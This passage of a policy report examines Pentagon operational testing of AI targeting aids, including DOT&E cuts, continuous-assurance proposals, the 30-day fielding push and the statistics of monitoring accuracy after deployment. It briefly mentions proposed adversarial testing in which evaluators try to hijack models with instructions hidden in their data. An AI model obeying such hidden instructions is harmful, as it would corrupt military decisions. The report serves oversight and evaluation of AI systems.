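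Hegseth's order also ended contractor support within seven days. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed DOT&E's store of test data. Action officers lost access to the data for about two months while they were taking over programs from departing colleagues. Losing access would be especially awkward for AI testing, because testers need earlier results to tell whether an updated model has improved. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data repository. It also found that DOT&E had lost secure workspace, which made oversight of classified programs harder.

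### Faster routes around testing

Action officers also worried that the military departments would use faster acquisition routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests. They worried most about the middle tier of acquisition, a route for quick prototyping and fielding that skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more middle-tier programs. By February 2026, the oversight list included 15 of about 110 such programs.

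Programs that are not on the list can still be tested, because the services have their own test agencies. GAO did not report a confirmed case of a service choosing the middle-tier route to avoid a test. But the law does not explicitly put middle-tier programs under DOT&E's oversight, and GAO raised the question of whether it should. Decision aids often start as prototypes, as the Joint Fires Network did, so the answer could determine whether DOT&E examines future ones before commanders depend on them.

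### Hegseth's case and the replies

Hegseth argued that DOT&E duplicated other offices' work and slowed the delivery of weapons. In the memo ordering the cuts, he cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and projected savings of $300 million a year. He later made the broader argument for faster acquisition in a speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A test office that considers only the risk of fielding too early will miss the danger to troops who wait years for a useful tool.

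The claim that DOT&E duplicates the services' work has some support, since the services run their own tests and GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some of DOT&E's processes. But the service test agencies report to the chiefs whose forces want the weapons, so they cannot fully replace an independent office.

The evidence that DOT&E delays programs is weaker. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E approved 87 of 88 test plans and 28 of 29 broader test strategies, and rejected the other two because there was too little money to validate the models. Rejections therefore blocked very few programs. Approvals can still be slow or come with demanding conditions, but Hegseth would need figures on time lost to show that DOT&E was a major cause of delay.

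Budget tables from the Pentagon comptroller appear to show the operational-testing account falling from $336 million in fiscal 2026 to $112 million in the request for 2027. The $224 million reduction is about three-quarters of the savings Hegseth projected, and Congress could still change it. The figure also leaves out the cost of repairing faults that better testing would have caught.

In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth which studies had produced the $300 million estimate. They wrote that the Pentagon had offered no justification for the reorganization as of May (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). By then DOT&E had also missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the cuts affected testing. Warren and Norcross want Hegseth to reverse the cuts, and point to a fiscal 2026 law that requires budget requests large enough for DOT&E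 to do its job.

Some critics suspect the cuts had another motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources who said that DOT&E's plans to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile shield had partly triggered the order. Their claim, even if true, would not settle whether the cuts were wise.

GAO's main warning is that weapons may reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls." This warning rests largely on interviews with action officers, who have an obvious interest in a bigger office. GAO identified no fielded weapon with a fault that the smaller staff had missed, but that is weak reassurance because an office that examines fewer programs will also find fewer faults. GAO explains convincingly why the risk has risen, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

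### Reports taken offline

Outsiders now have less material for checking whether the Pentagon has the testers and ranges it needs. By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports, including the one with the fiscal 2025 results, from public view on its website. Readers now need a Pentagon access card to see them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story, names Henninger as the director who ordered the removal. Carroll Quade was still acting director in March.

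Hiding reports that had been public for years does little to protect what is in them, though the concern is reasonable because AI makes it easier to piece together scattered facts. POGO found that the files were still on the website on August 17, with only the links removed, and posted its own links to them. Withholding future reports would keep more information from adversaries, but also from lawmakers' constituents and outside experts who use the reports to judge weapons programs. The law requires DOT&E to give Congress a version that is unclassified and free of distribution controls.

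### AI skills

Restoring DOT&E's old posts would not necessarily give it people who can test AI. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E wrote that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis, and that the Pentagon must recruit, train and keep more people with such skills. Its cyber test teams also need to know more about AI-based attack and defense. A tester who understands radar may not notice that a vision model was trained on the test images, or that an update has changed how the model performs in snow.

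Most posts in CDAO's Responsible AI Division were vacant in early 2026, which suggests that DOT&E cannot count on borrowing AI testers from CDAO. The division is a small part of CDAO, so the vacancies do not show how many AI testers the whole office has lost.

Automation could make up for some of the missing staff. DOT&E wants software that collects and analyzes test data in real time, which would spare action officers much routine work. DOT&E would first need better data systems and people who can check the software's output.

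DOT&E also plans to study the whole department's testing workforce to find where recent reductions have left gaps in expertise. In June 2026, GAO reported that DOT&E was separately analyzing its own staffing and workload at Congress's request. That analysis could show whether 45 civilian positions are enough for 173 programs.

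## Proposals for continuous assurance and the push for faster fielding

If a test result covers only one version of a decision aid, testers have to keep testing for as long as developers keep changing it. Continuous assurance therefore means that the evidence that a system works is renewed throughout the system's life, including after each update and during use. Several Pentagon offices and outside groups have proposed versions of it since 2024. In 2026, Pentagon leaders set out to field new AI models within weeks of their release, which leaves less time to gather evidence before troops depend on them.

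### How continuous assurance works

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, set out the process in most detail. They work at CDAO and two research organizations that advise the Pentagon. Their method starts with a claim that the system, when used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. Developers then build an "assurance case," a structured argument with evidence that the claim is true. For the missile-launcher aid, a full cycle might go like this:

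1. The program office states its claims, for example that the aid finds 90% of launchers in desert terrain by day.
2. Testers gather evidence for each claim from stored images, exercises with staff officers, and security and legal reviews.
3. Commanders use the aid only where the evidence supports it, so not yet in snow or at night.
4. Monitors track its performance in use and watch for data drift, a change in the incoming data such as a new satellite camera might cause.
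5. Testers reassess the aid at regular intervals, after each major change and whenever an unexpected risk appears.
6. If the evidence no longer supports a claim, someone with authority restricts the aid or withdraws it.

The framework covers the first five steps in some form but has no explicit step for withdrawing a system. It also leaves each organization to choose its own roles, test methods and pass marks. Programs can therefore save time by reusing existing safety and security reports. However, two programs could both follow the framework and still hold their decision aids to very different standards.

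Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument because separate reviews can miss faults that fall outside the scope of each. In their example, security testers look for familiar software flaws in a robot while a safety board checks its mechanical parts, and neither group asks whether altered sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. A decision aid could have a similar gap if one office secures the data layer, another measures the vision model's performance, and nobody tests the model against a decoy with markings designed to fool it.

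Continuous assurance differs from continuous security authorization, although both involve monitoring software in use. Before software can run on a Pentagon network, an official must accept its cybersecurity risk and grant it authority to operate. Kane and Chaudhry write that one authorization can take 12 to 18 months, and that reviewers examine a fixed version that is often obsolete by the time they finish. Continuous authorization replaces that single review with ongoing security checks. These checks do not test the quality of an aid's output, so an aid that wrongly ranks a fuel truck above a missile launcher could still pass them.

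### What the proposals would change

The earliest proposals mainly offer testers common methods. CDAO (2024) published four frameworks, covering the AI model, the people who use it, its integration with other systems, and its performance in operations. The office also runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which provides software tools for testing AI models. These tools can speed up retests of a model but not retests of the officers who use it.

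Continuous assurance also requires staff after fielding, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells programs to keep the test teams, tools and facilities that they might otherwise cut back. It concludes that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past" because developers keep retraining AI models. It says that extra rounds of testing will probably add cost and time, and that programs must write government access to test data into their contracts. The first edition leaves the problems of testing generative AI to later editions.

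How closely people can supervise each retest depends on how fast the system changes. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, gives three examples in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). A model that recognizes major combat equipment needs few updates, so testers can examine each one. A system for countering roadside bombs may need changes within days or hours, so most of the testing is automated and testers review the results. Electronic-warfare software that adapts during a fight changes too fast for human review, so engineers must set limits on its inputs and outputs and test those limits beforehand.

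A decision aid that receives a new model every month would fall between the first two examples. The board considered current methods generally adequate for recognizing combat equipment, partly because training data exist for different environments. Maven's drop in accuracy between Afghanistan and the Philippines suggests the board was too optimistic.

Retired general Jack Shanahan expects some wartime updates to arrive within hours. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he suggests placing qualified AI testers in combat units so that updates do not always have to go back to a central test facility. This would save time, but a tester inside the unit might struggle to reject a tool the commander wants.

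Shanahan was speaking at the launch of *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS that puts more weight on early development. It recommends that contracts require vendors to disclose which parts of a system use AI, and that operators work alongside developers from the start. Josh Wallin, who wrote it, described an AI pilot that easily beat a human in simulated dogfights. When researchers put it in a real aircraft, they found a problem that more simulator runs would not have revealed. The test pilots kept switching it off because of the same unusual maneuvers that had looked exciting in simulation.

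DOT&E plans to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Its evaluators would use data from all three, and from early versions of software already in the field. They would also work with companies to build diagnostics into the software. This could avoid much duplicated testing. But some of the data would come from contractors with a financial interest in the result, and DOT&E, which has lost much of its staff, may find it hard to check that data.

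The Defense Science Board also wanted testing to run continuously and proposed a repository for data from fielded systems. But it advised against merging the offices that oversee developmental and operational testing, because developmental testers work closely with a program while operational testers evaluate the result. DOT&E's plan is compatible with that advice as long as it merges the tests but keeps the final judgment independent.

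| Proposal | Main change | Who would judge the system |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO frameworks and JATIC | Common test methods and tools | No new decision-maker |
| Defense Science Board | Testing from early research through operations, with shared data from fielded systems | The existing oversight offices, kept separate |
| Department of Defense guidebook | Test teams that continue after fielding | Existing decision-makers, with more evidence from developmental testers |
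| Kapusta and colleagues | One assurance case that combines performance, safety, security and legal evidence | Reviewers named in each program's own plan |
| CNAS | Disclosure of AI components, shared simulations and early work with operators | Existing acquisition and test offices |
| DOT&E | Combined test stages and data from software in use | DOT&E, for programs it oversees |

The Defense Science Board comes closest to assigning responsibility for testing the whole network. It recommended that DOT&E use live and virtual tests to make sure that missions combining several services' systems work under operational conditions. In March 2026, DOT&E reported that it had taken a leading role in coordinating assessments of kill chains that cross service lines. This coordination is a first step toward responsibility for testing JADC2 as a whole, which the Pentagon's testing rules do not assign.

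### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on January 9. In it, Hegseth argues that the side with the fastest learning cycle will win the military AI race, and that commercial models improve so quickly that troops should not have to use ones that are months or years old. He says the military learns most by giving operators tools, collecting their feedback within days and updating the tools faster than the enemy can adapt. He accepts the added risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

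Hegseth directed CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The directive does not order every command to use every new model, so a targeting unit could still wait for test results.

The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that does not come from law. It cannot cancel DOT&E's legal duties, but parts of the Pentagon's AI test manual are only department policy, so the board may be able to waive them. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who sets up the board, also oversees developmental testing and CDAO.

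There is a good argument for frequent updates. Shanahan warned that a model nobody updates will go stale, and that an enemy could corrupt it until it is worse than having no AI. He also called it risky to rush systems into the field for fear of losing to China, because some will not work as intended in battle. Hegseth's strategy tracks deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and the last two guide future funding. It does not explicitly require a measure of accuracy. Usage is a poor substitute because officers who trust an unreliable aid too much will use it often.

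In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump argues that earlier rules slowed adoption and made the government dependent on single vendors while rivals pressed ahead. He calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," but also for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

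Another provision could help testers more directly. Trump ordered agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a vendor from quietly replacing the version that testers examined.

### The demand for independent testing

Kane and Chaudhry support removing outdated rules but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it fields. They say it relies on vendors' benchmarks and has no independent way to check them. They also argue that the 30-day target defeats its own purpose, because officers will avoid a model if nobody has established when it fails. That may happen, although the Patriot crews they cite trusted their system too much. In either case, officers would need better evidence about when the system fails.

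Some of their other points are weaker. They write that NSPM-11 requires deployment within a month, but that deadline comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text. They also cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, which is poor evidence about an aid that works from current military data. They are right, however, that the memorandum assigns no office to run the tests; it only names the officials who must write the methods.

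One proposal is for Congress to fund independent testing centers at universities and federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The centers would compare each new model with human analysts on classified operational data. They would also try to make the model hallucinate, try to hijack it with instructions hidden in its data, and measure how carefully officers check its output when working at wartime speed.

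The centers would be less dependent on vendors and on the offices that want to field the models. But Kane and Chaudhry acknowledge that methods for such tests barely exist, and that a security clearance alone takes most of a year. A center's results would also need to influence fielding decisions. Kane and Chaudhry write that a model with no proven accuracy against human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell," but they do not say who would keep it out.

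Testing at these centers might delay models less than Hegseth's strategy implies. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting a security authorization in under six months. If that is typical, the centers could test a model during its security review, so skipping their tests would save little time.

### What Congress has required

Congress has already ordered some of this work. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, examine three new bodies in the fiscal 2026 defense act:

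- A cross-functional team under CDAO, due by June 1, 2026, must write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assess major AI systems by January 2028.
- A task force, due by April 1, 2026, must promote "sandboxes," isolated computing environments where staff can try out and test AI without affecting operations.
- A steering committee, also due by April 1, must develop policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and report to Congress by January 31, 2027.

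Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had set up none of the three. But Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign, as of June 30, of whether the steering committee existed, and noted that the act does not require the Pentagon to announce it.

Even if it is finished on schedule, the framework would come 17 months after Hegseth set the 30-day target. The act also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. Maven almost certainly qualifies, but an aid used only by a targeting cell of 20 people would not, no matter how many strikes it influenced.

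A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, comes closer to continuous assurance. It would require the Pentagon to set rules for testing, human involvement and "rapid revalidation" of AI that recommends or influences the use of force. It would also create a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly. The full committee approved its version of the bill by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, 2026, according to MeriTalk. The Senate committee reported a separate bill on June 15, and the two chambers must agree on a text before any of these provisions can become law.

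### Whether monitoring can replace testing

Hegseth's emphasis on field experimentation raises the possibility of fielding a model first and finding its faults in use. Real operations expose a model to conditions that no test range can reproduce, but monitors need time to detect a fault, and the model keeps making mistakes in the meantime.

Suppose an aid was 90% accurate in tests and falls to 85% in use. Its monitors want a check with only a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy has not changed, and an 80% chance of catching the fall. The number of outputs they must check is approximately

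*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and 80%. If the monitors can check only one output in ten, the aid must produce 2,500 outputs before they have checked the 250 they need. Over those 2,500 outputs, it would make about 125 more errors than at its old accuracy.

At 55 targets a day, the rate that the XVIII Airborne Corps handled in one operation, it would take about 45 days to generate 2,500 outputs. If a new model arrived every 30 days, the monitors would never finish checking one version before the next arrived. At 5,000 targets a day, they could finish in half a day if they could check 250 of the outputs in that time.

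Monitoring works much better for sudden failures. If accuracy fell to 60%, the monitors would need only about 13 checked cases to detect it. Monitoring works worst when the problem affects a small part of the workload. If one image in ten shows snow and accuracy falls to 85% on those images alone, overall accuracy drops from 90% to 89.5%, and the monitors would need over 22,000 checked cases to detect the change. Checking 250 snow images separately would be far easier, but the monitors would first have to suspect that snow was the problem.

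All these calculations assume that someone knows the correct answer. On a test range, testers know where they put each launcher. In a war, an analyst can look at the image again but may repeat the model's mistake. Pictures taken after a strike cover only the targets attacked, and launchers that the model missed may leave no record. Monitors can therefore estimate precision much more easily than recall. The checked cases may also be the easy ones, which would make the aid look better than it is.

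Some test methods don't require knowing the correct answer. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests changing an input in a way that should not affect the result, such as rotating an image of a launcher, and checking whether the model still finds it. Testers can also compare several models' answers to the same question. The Defense Science Board recommends software that warns operators when incoming data differ from the training data. All three methods can reveal problems, but none proves that an answer is right. For example, two models that rely on the same outdated record could both recommend striking a building that has since become a school.

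Monitoring could replace much of the testing before use when mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, as with an aid that drafts supply reports. Wallin similarly said that the military should test a personnel system very differently from a weapon. If an aid proposes strikes, its errors could kill people before monitors find them. Commanders could reduce this risk by running a new model alongside the old one without acting on the new model's proposals, but that is itself a test before use.

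Monitoring also achieves little unless someone can act on a bad result. An officer can reject one proposal, and a commander might stop using an aid locally, but Maven serves every combatant command. DOT&E can report a problem, but the CDAO program office that manages Maven is part of an organization under pressure to deploy quickly. NSPM-11 seeks to prevent vendors from disabling a system on their own, even if they discover a dangerous fault. Neither the memorandum nor Hegseth's strategy names an official who must withdraw a failing aid or sets a level of accuracy below which it must be withdrawn.

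The Pentagon could settle both before fielding. For example, a rule could require the program office to restore the previous version if fewer than about 87% of 250 randomly checked outputs were correct, the alarm threshold for the check above. The office would then have to keep the previous version ready. This is not always possible, as the forced removal of Claude from vendors' Pentagon products showed.
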